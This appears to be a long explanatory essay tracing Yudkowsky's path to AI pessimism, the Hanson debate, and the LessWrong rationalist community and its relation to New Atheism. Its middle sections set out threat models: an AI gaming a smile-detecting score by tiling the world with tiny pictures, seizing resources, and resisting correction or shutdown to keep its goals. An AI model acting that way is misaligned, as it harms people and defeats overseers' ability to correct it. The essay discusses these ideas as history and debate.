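The gradual change made his mistake harder to see. With a fallback, he could admit a 10 percent chance he had been wrong, and later 20 percent, without reconsidering the whole plan. By June 2002 he was answering questions about Friendly AI on SL4, a newer mailing list of his. The name stood for "shock level four", the top of his scale for how strange a future people could contemplate calmly. In one answer he said he had first wanted to give an AI his own appreciation of "life, truth, and joy". He had switched to having it help people get what they chose, because without an objective morality people could legitimately disagree about such things. He had not ruled out an objective morality, and said his design could handle one if it existed.

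### The science fiction story

The decisive idea came from a story he was trying to write. The plot involved a mindless device that made a chosen outcome happen through a physical effect that worked backwards in time. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which designs eyes and wings without thinking. He realised that all three restrict the future to a narrow range of possibilities, and he called anything that does this an optimization process.

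This change of vocabulary removed the assumption that had reassured him. People who picture a mind pursuing a goal tend to imagine someone who might notice that the goal is silly. It makes no sense to expect that of the device in the story, which just produces the outcome. Yudkowsky now thought of an AI the same way. It would predict which actions lead to which outcomes, score the outcomes with a formula, and steer towards whatever scored highest. Nothing in its design would make it prefer a formula that people liked.

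He then looked back at his 1997 design. A machine that does not yet know the purpose of life can still collect things that would be useful for any purpose, such as computers and energy, and it never has a reason to stop. He concluded that his design would have turned everything within reach into "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use", and wiped out humanity in the process.

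In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, published on 30 September 2008, Yudkowsky dated this change to late 2002. The LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts it in 2003. By either date, the institute had existed for at least two years.

In the same essay he asked why he had pressed on after noticing the problem. He compared himself to a teenager who knows that accidents happen but doesn't wear a seat belt because he doesn't feel that one could happen to him. Even when he accepted that nanotechnology could destroy humanity, he had assumed that the Singularity would go well if people lived to see it. He now understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", even if he followed the rules of science and had the best project in the field. He decided to stop, admit that he did not know how to build a safe AI, and write no code until he did. A few days after this essay he published *Beyond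 the Reach of God*, a thought experiment he had invented "to smash my own optimism".

A reader, apparently Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, argued that working out how to make AI friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI. A group that insisted on solving friendliness first was therefore unlikely to win the race. Another reader replied that there was no point in winning with a machine that would kill you. Both were right, and researchers have struggled with the problem ever since, because a cautious group protects the world only if it can also persuade or outpace the less cautious ones.

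In 2008, Yudkowsky was pessimistic about what AI would do by default, but he still thought the problem had a solution and was not yet pessimistic about people's chances of finding it. He had been looking for one for years. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer to the people they wished to be. He wrote that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name for the machine than "Artificial Intelligence". The institute became nearly certain of doom only after 2020.

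This history has made some readers wonder how far to trust him. One commenter on the 2008 essay asked how much his "gross past failures" had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions from each stage of his career. Its author accepts that Yudkowsky has probably thought about the subject more than anyone, and later said the post should have either dropped its overall claim about how much to defer to him or defended it more explicitly. The 1999 forecasts do look bad, since the nanotechnological war he expected before 2015 did not happen. They are a good reason to discount his probabilities, but a weaker reason to doubt his argument, which other people can check for themselves. No experiment had changed his mind, because no AI in 2002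 was capable enough to test the argument on.

### The argument for disaster by default

He set out the case for a wider audience in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), which circulated as a draft from 31 August of that year and came out in 2008 in a book that Bostrom co-edited. Together with his essays of the period, it gives an argument with four premises:

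1. Intelligence and goals can vary independently. A mind can be extremely good at getting results and still want something that people would consider pointless. Bostrom later named this the orthogonality thesis.
2. Most goals make survival and resources useful. A machine can do more of almost anything if it has more energy and computers and if nobody switches it off. It does not need to hate people to take what they live on.
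3. Human values are complex, and a near miss may be worthless. A future with everything people value except novelty might consist of one excellent afternoon repeated forever.
4. A fast rise in ability may leave no second try. If an AI goes from harmless to unstoppable in days or weeks, its makers cannot correct a mistake after seeing what it does.

The first premise removes the reason to expect a superintelligence to be kind. The second implies that an indifferent one would be dangerous, the third that a rough attempt at good values might not help, and the fourth that people could not learn by trial and error.

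One example in the chapter came from Bill Hibbard, an American computer scientist. He had suggested that machines could learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that engineers could then make human happiness the goal of more powerful machines. Suppose engineers train a program on millions of photographs until it reliably gives smiling faces a high score, then tell a much more capable AI to maximise the total score. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by telling jokes and helping people with their problems, so everyone is pleased with it.

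Once the AI can manufacture things on a very small scale, it has an easier way to get a high score, because the program that scores images may rate a tiny picture of a smile as highly as a real one. If each picture is a thousandth of a millimetre across, a trillion of them fit on one square metre, which is about 125 for every person alive. The AI has no reason to stop there, and people are using land and energy that could go into more pictures. It has understood its instructions, but the engineers asked for a high score when they wanted happy people, and the difference did not show while the AI was weak.

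Hibbard replied that this kind of failure does not apply to reinforcement learning in general, in which a system keeps learning from the results of its actions. If people reprimanded it for the first few pictures, it would learn not to make them. This is a good answer as long as people can still reprimand it. Under the second premise, a machine that foresaw the correction and was strong enough to prevent it would have a reason to do so. The example therefore depends a lot on how suddenly the machine becomes strong.

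The conclusion is also less certain than any one premise. Someone who gives each of the four an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together only 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41 percent. At 95 percent each, they should give about 81 percent, so two people who both find every premise likely can still disagree widely about the conclusion. Even if a premise is false, AI could still cause a disaster in some other way, for instance by helping a dictator.

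### Hanson's objections

Hanson still doubted, as he had on the extropians' list, that any one AI could outgrow everybody else. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued about it for several weeks on *Overcoming Bias*, though both agreed that machines as intelligent as people would transform the world. The institute later collected the posts in a book.

Hanson asked readers to imagine an investor who receives a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that are good for improving each other. It plans to keep the improvements secret and use them only to make better tools, until it is productive enough to take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what evidence would convince the investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. Companies have always used tools to make better tools, yet none has done anything like this. His real example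 was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in the 1960s tried to build computer tools that would make his team better at building tools. Engelbart's work was brilliant, but it did not enable his team to take over the world.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse makes an engineer slightly faster but doesn't improve the engineer's brain, which does most of the engineering. An AI that rewrites its own program improves its ability to make further improvements. The effect resembles a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 more, the first brings about ten in total and then progress stops. If each leads to 1.1, the fiftieth round contains about 117 improvements, and the rounds keep growing. Because such a small change in the ratio determines whether progress stops or accelerates, Yudkowsky thought it would be a strange coincidence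 if progress settled at a pace that people could comfortably follow.

Hanson preferred to reason from history. The world economy doubled roughly every thousand years in the age of farming and has doubled about every fifteen years since industrialization. A similar jump could bring the doubling time down to weeks or months. But neither farming nor industry allowed one small group to take everything, because ideas leaked and people traded. Britain industrialized first and gained a great deal, but its rivals copied the machines. Yudkowsky replied that the brains behind those changes were all much the same. He thought the appearance of humans was a better comparison. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet chimpanzees have not been able to copy what people do with it.

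They also disagreed about what intelligence consists of. Hanson thought it was mostly a huge collection of knowledge and small tricks, which no single project could gather alone. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into how minds work to matter more. Hanson worried that talk of a winner-take-all contest would encourage rivals to treat AI development as a total war. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky called it unfair to describe his plan as a declaration of total war on the rest of humanity, because he wanted a superintelligence to leave people free to run their own lives.

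Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson persuaded the other, and nobody in 2008 had the evidence needed to answer Hanson's UberTool question. Yudkowsky partly accepted this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He proposed that both sides write down how much extra intelligence a given investment of intelligence would produce, so that historical evidence could prove some of the answers wrong.

### What researchers still dispute

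In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made a harsher version of the argument in a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped page *AI Ethics* reviews the debate around it but takes no side, because so many well-qualified experts disagree about whether superintelligence is possible, whether it is near and whether it would end humanity.

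Few of them dispute that the first premise describes something possible. The argument is over whether it describes the systems that companies build. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing and then reward them for behaving well, which might make roughly human values much more likely than if goals were picked at random from all those a mind could have. Yudkowsky's side replies that training rewards behaviour that looks good to the trainers, and that many different goals could produce that behaviour.

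The case for the third premise has changed most since 2008. A current language model can easily explain why a wall of tiny smiling faces is not a happy population, so describing human values to a machine looks less difficult than it did. Defenders of the argument answer that an AI can know what people want without wanting it too. The dispute then returns to the first premise, and to whether training shapes a system's aims as well as its answers.

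The fourth premise is probably the most contested. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even very capable AI will take decades to change the economy, which would give people time to find and fix its faults. So far progress has come through many successive models from competing companies, much as Hanson expected, and their makers have corrected a lot of mistakes. But those companies now use AI to help build the next models, which is the feedback Yudkowsky was describing. Methods that work on a system people can switch off also may not work on one that could stop them from doing so.

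## How did a website about clear thinking lead its readers to worry about AI?

Yudkowsky wrote two chapters for the book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited, one on his argument about AI and the other on the mistakes people make when they think about disasters. After several years of trying to get people to help with AI, he had decided that most of them could not judge the argument until they reasoned better in general.

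He said so openly in March 2009, in an essay now online as Read the Sequences' *Rationality*. After years of slow progress at the institute, he wrote, he threw up his hands and "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". "Recursed", a programmer's word, here means putting a problem aside to work on another that it depends on.

In 2011 he explained the same thing with a joke, saying that saving the world through AI research could never compete for donations with a Society for Treating Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens unless donors knew a few facts about their own minds. One of these is scope insensitivity, which means that people's feelings about a problem hardly change with its size. In an example he often used, economists asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88.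 Someone who feels the same about all three numbers may also feel much the same about a disaster that kills a million people and one that kills everybody, and so be unmoved by Bostrom's sums about the value of the future.

Davis (2025), who has been part of the community since its early days, offered a similar explanation when speaking to Cade Metz, a *New York Times* reporter writing a book about it. Most educated people think of religion when they hear about immortality and superintelligence, and Davis suspects that this is why Yudkowsky had to "back up" and teach people how to reason before they would listen. Davis points out that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the same sort of predictions without teaching people how to reason, and no comparable movement formed around him.

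### From biases to AI

An early version of *Overcoming Bias* listed 21 contributors, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. They included Bostrom, Sandberg and Finney, who had already argued about superintelligence on the extropians' list. Yudkowsky soon wrote far more than most of them. In *Overcoming Bias*, a page on his website, he recalls posting every day from August 2007 to May 2009 and getting about a quarter of a million page views a month. He suggested reading the essays in chronological order, because the later ones depend heavily on the earlier ones.

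The first essays hardly mention AI. LessWrong's *Article summaries* begin with an essay from 2006 that compares rationality to a martial art that anybody with a human brain can train in. In 2015 the institute published the collected essays as a six-part e-book. *Rationality: From AI to Zombies was released today* describes the first two parts as covering what makes a belief work and why people are so bad at changing their minds.

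Yudkowsky's standard example of changing one's mind correctly was a medical test, which he had used in an online introduction to Bayes' theorem before the blog existed. Suppose that 1 percent of the women who go for breast screening have cancer. The test finds 80 percent of the cancers, but it also gives a false alarm to 9.6 percent of the healthy women. A woman tests positive. Many doctors, when researchers asked them, put her chance of having cancer at 70 or 80 percent. It is easier to see the right answer by imagining 1,000 women:

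- 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive.
- 990 do not have cancer, and about 95 of them test positive anyway.

That makes 103 positive tests, of which 8 are correct, so her chance is 8 ÷ 103, or about 7.8 percent. If she takes a second test whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, and it is also positive, her chance rises to about 41 percent. Rationalists call this "updating". The evidence changes the belief by a definite amount, so it is a mistake either to jump straight to 80 percent or to stay at 1 percent.

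The next step is to give probabilities even to events that have never happened. In the letter to Metz, Davis calls this a big part of the rationalist philosophy. A weather forecaster can give a 70 percent chance of sun, and rationalists think people can give a probability for an AI catastrophe too. A reader who accepts this has to choose a number rather than dismiss the idea because it sounds like science fiction, and even 5 percent would be alarming.

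The screening figures come from counting thousands of women, but nobody has comparable data on civilisations that built a superintelligence. People can use Bayes' theorem to update their estimates, but it is little help in choosing a starting estimate, so two people who apply it perfectly could still end up with estimates of 1 percent and 50 percent.

In late 2007 Yudkowsky wrote about evolution. Some biologists had once expected animals to have fewer young when food was short, for the good of the group. In the 1970s Michael Wade tested a version of this idea by repeatedly breeding flour beetles from the groups with the smallest populations. The beetles evolved to eat each other's eggs and larvae rather than to limit their own breeding. The biologists had imagined the solution they would have liked, and Yudkowsky wanted readers to notice how badly people predict a process that does not think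 like them.

According to *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), a reader's summary of the essays on ethics, Yudkowsky had to write about evolution and about how easily people lose sight of their purposes before he could show people what was wrong with their solutions to the problem of Friendly AI. People who hear about the problem usually respond at once with an "amazingly simple utility function", which is a short formula for scoring how good an outcome is. Yudkowsky also asked readers to imagine all the minds that could exist, with every human mind in one tiny dot. In this picture, it makes little sense to ask what "AIs" will want, because the word covers nearly every mind outside the dot.

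Decision theory came next. Yudkowsky was very interested in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle philosophers had been arguing about since 1969. A being that predicts people's choices with 99 percent accuracy shows you two boxes and lets you take either the closed box or both. The open box contains $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the being predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The being has already made its prediction and left.

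Taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking one, whatever is in the closed box. But the people who take only the closed box leave with an average of

0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000,

and the people who take both leave with

0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

Yudkowsky argued for taking one box because he thought a rational person should end up rich. Most of his readers came to agree. In LessWrong's 2012 survey, 61 percent of respondents said they would take one box and 7 percent said they would take both. Among professional philosophers polled in 2009, 31 percent favored taking both and 21 percent favored taking one.

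A computer program could easily be in the situation the puzzle describes, since anyone with a copy can run it and find out what it will do. Yudkowsky also wanted to know what a machine would do if it could rewrite itself. His example was Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it. A machine would keep its goals for the same reason, whether they were good or bad. Yudkowsky admitted that this argument was informal. The existing mathematics broke down when he applied it to a machine that rewrites the part of itself that does the rewriting, and he was still working on the problem in 2011.

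By the autumn of 2008, when Yudkowsky wrote about his own change of mind and debated Hanson, regular readers had already met most of his case that AI would lead to disaster by default. They had learned from the beetle example not to expect kindness from a process that is only good at getting results, and the example of Gandhi's pill suggested that such a process would resist correction. They had also learned to multiply a small probability by a large number of lives. Each lesson is fairly sound on its own. But people who disagreed with the early essays had little reason to read the later ones, so those who finished were partly the readers who had found Yudkowsky convincing from the start.

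### A novel, workshops and a vocabulary

Few people read all of the Sequences. In *2011 Survey Results*, 23 percent of respondents said they had read almost all of them, and 8 percent said they had never looked at them. The ideas reached many others in easier forms.

The most successful was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky published online in instalments from February 2010 to March 2015. In his version, Harry's aunt has married an Oxford professor, and the boy arrives at the school of magic with a scientific education. He runs experiments on spells and lectures his classmates on their biases. By 2012, 56 percent of survey respondents had read every chapter published so far, more than twice the share who had read nearly all of the Sequences. AI is not part of the plot, but notes published with the chapters directed readers to LessWrong. When the institute asked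 its larger donors of 2013 how they had first heard of it, four named the novel.

Readers also began to meet in person. In a 2013 survey, 29 percent of respondents had been to a LessWrong meetup, a third of them regularly, and 53 people had dated somebody they met through the community.

The Center for Applied Rationality, or CFAR, started as a summer camp that people around the institute ran in 2011, and took its name the following year. Its multi-day workshops taught techniques for everyday life. One was to imagine that a plan has failed and ask what went wrong, which tends to reveal problems that people miss when they only ask whether it will work. By the end of 2013, 105 of the survey's respondents had attended a full workshop. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave CFAR a little over $1 million for two years of general work and another $304,000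 for a summer programme.

Scott Alexander, who ran LessWrong's surveys, published the first post on *Slate Star Codex* in February 2013. The blog briefly brought readers to LessWrong, and 20 people in that year's survey said they had come from it, more than from any other blog but one. Alexander wrote about medicine and politics as well as AI, and he was much funnier than most of LessWrong, so people could read him for years without caring about superintelligence. According to the EA Forum's short history of LessWrong, Yudkowsky turned mainly to fiction at about the same time. LessWrong still had plenty of readers, but the number of survey respondents who had written for its main section barely changed, from 102 in 2012 to 103 in 2013, and the site declined soon afterwards.

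The community's vocabulary spread further than its essays. In *Rat Traps*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Han lists eight terms typical of rationalist writing and says that much of this vocabulary has "leaked into Silicon Valley at large". Besides "updating" and "Bayesian", the list includes "inferential distance", the number of steps a speaker must explain before a listener can follow, and "ugh field", a subject someone avoids because thinking about it has become unpleasant. The rationalists did not invent all eight; "orthogonal", for example, is an ordinary mathematical term. The site did not convert Han, who found LessWrong in 2015, enjoyed the Sequences, never went to a meetup, and eventually got bored with people who repeated the jargon.

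Many outsiders know the site mainly for Roko's basilisk. In July 2010 a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it was possible but did not help create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for five years. The ban made the idea famous, and for years people on Reddit and other forums brought it up to mock LessWrong.

### What readers feared most

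According to LessWrong's *Topic That Must Not Be Named*, Yudkowsky banned discussion of the Singularity and human-level AI on the new site until the end of April 2009, so that these topics would not dominate it before it had found its own character. Users joked about the topics, and the institute, that must not be named.

The first survey, a few weeks after the launch, shows that many of them had views on the subject anyway. *Survey Results* reports answers from 166 people, nearly all of them men, with a median age of 25. Of the 114 who had an opinion about the Singularity, 85 agreed with Yudkowsky's version and 29 with Hanson's. Their median guess for when it would happen was 2067. The results do not show which catastrophe they feared most, but later surveys included that question.

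| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 166 | 1,090 | 1,195 | 1,636 |
| Atheists | 85% | 83% | 83% | 79% |
| Found the site through the Harry Potter novel | – | 18% | 22% | 24% |
| Had been to a meetup | – | 23% | 27% | 29% |
| Feared an engineered pandemic most | – | 18% | 23% | 23% |
| Feared AI most | – | 17% | 14% | 14% |

Other blogs sent LessWrong about as many readers as the novel did. Of these blogs, respondents to all three later surveys named *Common Sense Atheism* most often. Its author, Luke Muehlhauser, lost his Christian faith, discovered Yudkowsky's essays and was running the Singularity Institute by the end of 2011. Most LessWrong readers were atheists before they heard much about AI, and the site's anti-religious essays were written for readers who already were.

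AI was the second most common fear in 2011, close behind engineered pandemics, and fell to third in the next two years, when slightly more people chose environmental collapse. The wording of the question may have reduced the share who chose AI. In 2012 it asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90 percent of humanity before 2100. The median respondent in 2011 expected the Singularity in 2080, which would leave only twenty years for an AI to cause such a disaster.

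These readers were still much gloomier than most people. On average, the 2011 respondents gave humanity a 68 percent chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe on that scale. Many had accepted that civilisation was in danger before they agreed with Yudkowsky about the cause.

The most committed readers were closer to his view. One user scored 822 respondents to the 2011 survey on how long they had been in the community, how much of the Sequences they had read and how many votes their posts had earned. Those with high scores were more likely to name AI as the greatest danger, expected the Singularity sooner, and thought a catastrophe more likely. The essays may have persuaded them, or people who already worried about AI may have read more and stayed longer. Separating these explanations would have required surveying the same people before and after they read the Sequences.

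So AI came first for Yudkowsky, but not for most of the people who read him between 2009 and 2013.

### Was rationality a recruiting tool?

Critics have concluded that Yudkowsky already believed AI would probably destroy the world and needed supporters, so he built a school of reasoning whose best students would agree with him. Some of those involved have come close to confirming this. In October 2025, Metz asked Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, what the group's goal had been when it began to meet in 2008. According to a transcript published by Davis, who was there, Vassar pointed to a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and said that "everybody's goal all the time has been this". He saw nothing suspicious in this, because he thought the danger was obvious to anybody who was trying to find the truth.

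Yudkowsky had admitted most of the charge in the essay explaining his motives. He wrote that the site had a "not-so-hidden agenda", since many causes benefit when people think more clearly. He gave atheism and marijuana legalisation as examples and called his own institute an unusually extreme case. He expected many of the people he taught to choose other causes, and he thought that was fine. He asked supporters of every cause to share the work of teaching, and to describe their projects as a cool thing to do rather than the best thing anyone could do.

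Not every reader liked this. When LessWrong readers later reread the old essays, a commenter in *Seq Rerun Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* objected that people who believe their project is the best ought to say so and criticise the others. The commenter suggested that a truce between causes is "exactly the sort of thing that someone with a bad project" would want.

The surveys suggest that the site was an inefficient recruiting tool. In 2012 and 2013, at least three quarters of those who answered the question about donations had given nothing to the institute or CFAR in the past year, and most respondents named a danger other than AI as the greatest. What happened to CFAR is better evidence for the critics. It had presented itself as a place to learn to think better for any purpose, but in December 2016 it announced that it would focus on helping people work on AI safety.

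Yudkowsky's motive doesn't make his lessons false, but it is a reason to check whether he chose only those that make people readier to accept the argument about AI. Several do, because they warn against ignoring large numbers or rejecting an idea for sounding strange. Others make people more skeptical of it. He often wrote about the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of finding a detailed story more likely than a simple one, although every added detail can only make it less likely. In an experiment from the early 1980s, forecasters thought it more probable that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then break off relations than that the United States would break off relations for any reason. A detailed account of how an AI takes over the world invites the same error, which Yudkowsky taught his readers to recognize.

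It is harder to show that the lessons worked. In the surveys, people answered a factual question and said how sure they were of their answer. In 2011 they had to guess when Isaac Newton published his *Principia*. On average they were 34 percent confident, and 42 percent were right, which Alexander considered a good result. A year later they had to name the year of Thomas Bayes's birth to within twenty years. Of the people who were about 50 percent sure, only 17 percent were right, and users who had been around for at least two years did no better. Each year's test used only one question, so a single wrong assumption, such as that Bayesian statistics must be fairly modern, could mislead nearly everybody. But the community said its members worried about AI because they had learned to think more clearly, and in these years it had very little evidence of that improvement.

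## What did the rationalists share with New Atheism, and where did they part from it?

Yudkowsky agreed with the New Atheists that God does not exist. He grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and lost his faith when he was young. He began posting on *Overcoming Bias* within a few months of the publication of *The God Delusion*, when people were arguing about God all over the internet. The essays that taught LessWrong's readers to reason took many of their examples of bad reasoning from religion.

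### Religion as the standard example of error

In "Belief in Belief" (2007), Yudkowsky retold Carl Sagan's story about a man who says there is a dragon in his garage. When visitors can't see it, he says it is invisible. When they offer to listen for its breathing, he says it makes no sound. When they offer to throw flour in the air to show its outline, he says flour passes through it. The man has an excuse for every test, so some part of him must already expect the tests to find nothing. Yudkowsky concluded that the man doesn't quite believe in the dragon but believes he ought to. The phrase "belief in belief" comes from Dennett, who had used it about religion in *Breaking the Spell*.

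Another essay from that summer, "Religion's Claim to be Non-Disprovable", concerns the prophet Elijah, who challenged the priests of Baal to a public test. Each side laid a bull on an altar and asked its god to set it on fire. Yudkowsky saw this as an experiment, and took it to show that people in biblical times expected a god to make a visible difference. He argued that believers began to say religion couldn't be disproved only after the evidence had gone against it. Dawkins had attacked the same defence a year earlier, when he treated the existence of God as a scientific hypothesis.

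Rationalists and New Atheists both took beliefs literally. If someone said that prayer works or that scripture is true, they asked what would count as evidence and what else would follow. They thought it slightly dishonest to keep a belief for comfort. Both also argued in blog posts and long comment threads. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that many early rationalists came of age intellectually in "the Dawkins days". They learned many of their main lessons by disagreeing with believers, often including their own parents.

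### Religion as a symptom

Yudkowsky distinguished his aim from the New Atheists' in *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, published on 12 March 2009, soon after LessWrong opened. He compared religion to a canary killed by gas in a coal mine. The bird's death warns miners of the gas, but throwing out the bird doesn't remove the gas. Similarly, he believed that if all religion vanished overnight, people would still have the habits of thought that had made it possible.

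He asked readers to design a course that would cause students to lose their religion without mentioning religion. Five years later, somebody would survey the students and compare them with a control group. The course would cover what evidence is, why to prefer simple explanations over complicated ones that fit the facts equally well, and how to tell a real answer from a phrase that only stops people asking. He thought a quick introduction to nearly all of it would fit into one undergraduate course.

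As proof that even the best scientists lacked this training, Yudkowsky named two religious Nobel laureates, Robert Aumann and Richard Smalley, Drexler's opponent in the dispute over nanotechnology. Aumann fits the argument less well. He proved a theorem, very popular among rationalists, that two people who start from the same beliefs and reason perfectly cannot go on disagreeing once each knows the other's opinion. He is an observant Jew who plainly understands the mathematics of evidence, so perhaps people can learn everything on Yudkowsky's list and not apply it to their religion.

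Psychologists have tried something a little like Yudkowsky's experiment. In 2012 Will Gervais and Ara Norenzayan reported that students who had looked at a picture of Rodin's statue *The Thinker* rated their belief in God at 41 out of 100 on average, against 62 for students who had looked at a discus thrower. A later team repeated this with more than 900 people and found no effect. Looking at a statue is very different from taking a course, so the failed replication doesn't refute his conjecture, but the conjecture has little experimental support. LessWrong's surveys can't provide that support either, because most readers were already atheists when they arrived.

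Yudkowsky thought religion did serious harm and that fighting the harm came first, and he did not mean any of this as an attack on what he called the neo-atheist movement. But even if Dawkins, Dennett, Harris and Hitchens won everywhere, he wrote, "the real work of rationalists will be only just beginning". The New Atheists wanted fewer people to believe in God, while Yudkowsky wanted people to reason better and expected fewer believers as a by-product.

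### A world in which anything can happen

Yudkowsky's atheism also bears directly on his pessimism. *Beyond the Reach of God*, from October 2008, starts with what he expected of God as a child. He knew that God would not fetch him a lemonade from the refrigerator, but he assumed that God would step in before anything became too horrible. Yudkowsky suspected that many people who give up God keep that assumption without noticing.

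He used the Game of Life to get rid of it. In this mathematical game, invented by John Conway, each cell on a grid is either alive or dead. A cell with three living neighbours is alive on the next turn, a cell with two stays as it is, and every other cell is dead. These rules are enough to build a computer out of cells, so in principle a large enough grid could contain creatures that think and suffer.

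If one of these creatures tortured another in a game running on a real computer, God could intervene. But even God could not change what the rules mathematically lead to from a given starting pattern. Those rules depend only on numbers of neighbours, so nothing in them protects the victim, however innocent the victim or great the pain. Yudkowsky claims that people live in a universe of this kind.

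He admitted he had once felt that human extinction was "not allowed". He thought other self-described rationalists felt the same way about democracy or technology. They might grant that an invention could kill many people, but not that its harm could outweigh the good done by all earlier inventions. He wanted them to ask what would prevent such an outcome.

This argument only removes a reason for ruling extinction out, so a reader can accept every step and still put the risk at one in a million. Yudkowsky accepted this, writing that people who cannot imagine such a disaster happening under natural law are not yet ready to argue about its probability. He needed his separate argument about AI to justify expecting a disaster. The essay ends hopefully, with people building the protections that nature left out, perhaps with the help of a superintelligence.

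### Deep atheism

In 2024 Carlsmith called this outlook "deep atheism". In his terms, a shallow atheist only stops believing in God, while a deep atheist also looks for anything else that people trust the way believers trust God, and stops trusting that.

Carlsmith collects examples from nature that rationalists and Dawkins both like to use, such as wasp larvae that eat caterpillars alive from the inside. He also checked one of Yudkowsky's favourites, Wade's cannibal flour beetles, which had served for years as a lesson in not believing what one would like to believe. He found a chart in the paper Yudkowsky had cited showing that the beetles bred from the smallest groups ate fewer eggs and larvae than the control group did. The result Yudkowsky described may come from a different paper.

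The next candidates are parents, teachers, traditions and governments. Yudkowsky wrote that losing trust in the sanity of the people around him started his growth as a rationalist. Many rationalists feel similarly about death. They think a sane society would work much harder to prevent it, and they take society's calm as a sign that nobody competent is in charge.

This outlook's distrust finally extends to intelligence, which leads to the fear of AI. Some philosophers think there are moral facts, independent of what anyone wants, that reason can find. If they are right, a machine that started out wanting only paperclips might think hard about ethics and reform, which could support the young Yudkowsky's trust in superintelligence. Carlsmith says Yudkowsky now sees this view as a last remnant of faith. To him, the only thing left to trust is what people happen to care about, such as love and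 friendship. Evolution gave people those feelings, and an AI need not share them.

Carlsmith argues that a deep atheist would need strong evidence to expect kindness from the universe rather than indifference. His first example is a murder that any of a million people could have committed, so each starts with a one in a million chance of being guilty. If the police find a clue that is 1,000 times more likely if a man called Mortimer did it, his chance rises to only about one in 1,000. A detective who concentrates on Mortimer from the start has therefore skipped most of the work needed to single him out. Carlsmith then compares the universe to a shaken box of sand. If "good" means a sandcastle, hardly any of the ways the sand could fall are good, and without God nobody has arranged it.

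Carlsmith has considerable doubts about this reasoning. It depends on what counts as good. If all that matters is that nobody suffers, almost every arrangement of sand is fine. The reasoning also stops mattering once there is evidence to look at. Most possible arrangements of atoms are not cars, but the streets are full of cars because people build them.

Carlsmith also thinks deep atheists often confuse the claim that the world could, for all anyone knows in advance, be terrible with the claim that a particular parent, agency or technology is in fact untrustworthy. Only evidence can show the second, and someone who follows the evidence may well find that many things deserve trust. Carlsmith borrows a point from another rationalist, Kaj Sotala, that constant vigilance uses up time and energy, so the mere possibility of danger can't justify it. Rechecking a bridge that officials have inspected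 is a waste of effort unless you are better at inspecting bridges than they are. Carlsmith adds that people can end up with no one to rely on because they have decided that everyone else is less capable than they are. He finds Yudkowsky much more convincing about death than about the incompetence of other people.

Still, he admires the honesty. He remembers his first rationalist winter solstice ceremony, held soon after Donald Trump's election, where the speakers' message was that "it might not be OK; we don't know". He was grateful that nobody offered comfort without evidence. He also says that talking to people who aren't worried about AI sometimes relieves a tension he hadn't noticed.

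### The hopeful story

New Atheists generally told a more cheerful story about history. In *The God Delusion*, Dawkins argued that moral attitudes keep moving in the same broad direction whatever the churches say, citing the end of slavery and votes for women. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and prominent atheist, made the fullest case for progress in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Its chapters on health, wealth, peace, safety, knowledge and happiness are nearly all about improvement. In *Review of Steven Pinker’s Enlightenment Now*, Aaronson describes the book's subject as a "ratchet of progress", after the wheel that turns only one way.

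Pinker does not think progress is automatic, so *Beyond the Reach of God* does not directly answer him. He borrows the economist Paul Romer's distinction between complacent optimism, like that of a child waiting for presents on Christmas morning, and conditional optimism, like that of a child who wants a treehouse and sees that wood, nails and some friends would be enough to build one. Pinker is a conditional optimist, and someone who is pessimistic only about what will happen if people don't act could be one too. He and Yudkowsky disagree about the evidence. Pinker thinks the last 250 years show that people solve their problems, including those their own inventions cause. Yudkowsky replies that people can learn little about the first unsurvivable problem from a record of survivable ones.

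They also differed on how to make people more rational. Yudkowsky set out to train individuals. In The New York Times' *Steven Pinker Thinks Your Sense of Imminent Doom Is Wrong* (2021), Pinker said that people become rational mainly by setting rules for a community, whose members can then correct each other's biases. On that view, a small group that distrusts most institutions and reasons from its own premises takes a considerable risk.

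Not every New Atheist was optimistic about the future, however. Sam Harris warned in *The End of Faith* that modern weapons had made religious conflict a threat to human survival.

### Harris and Torres

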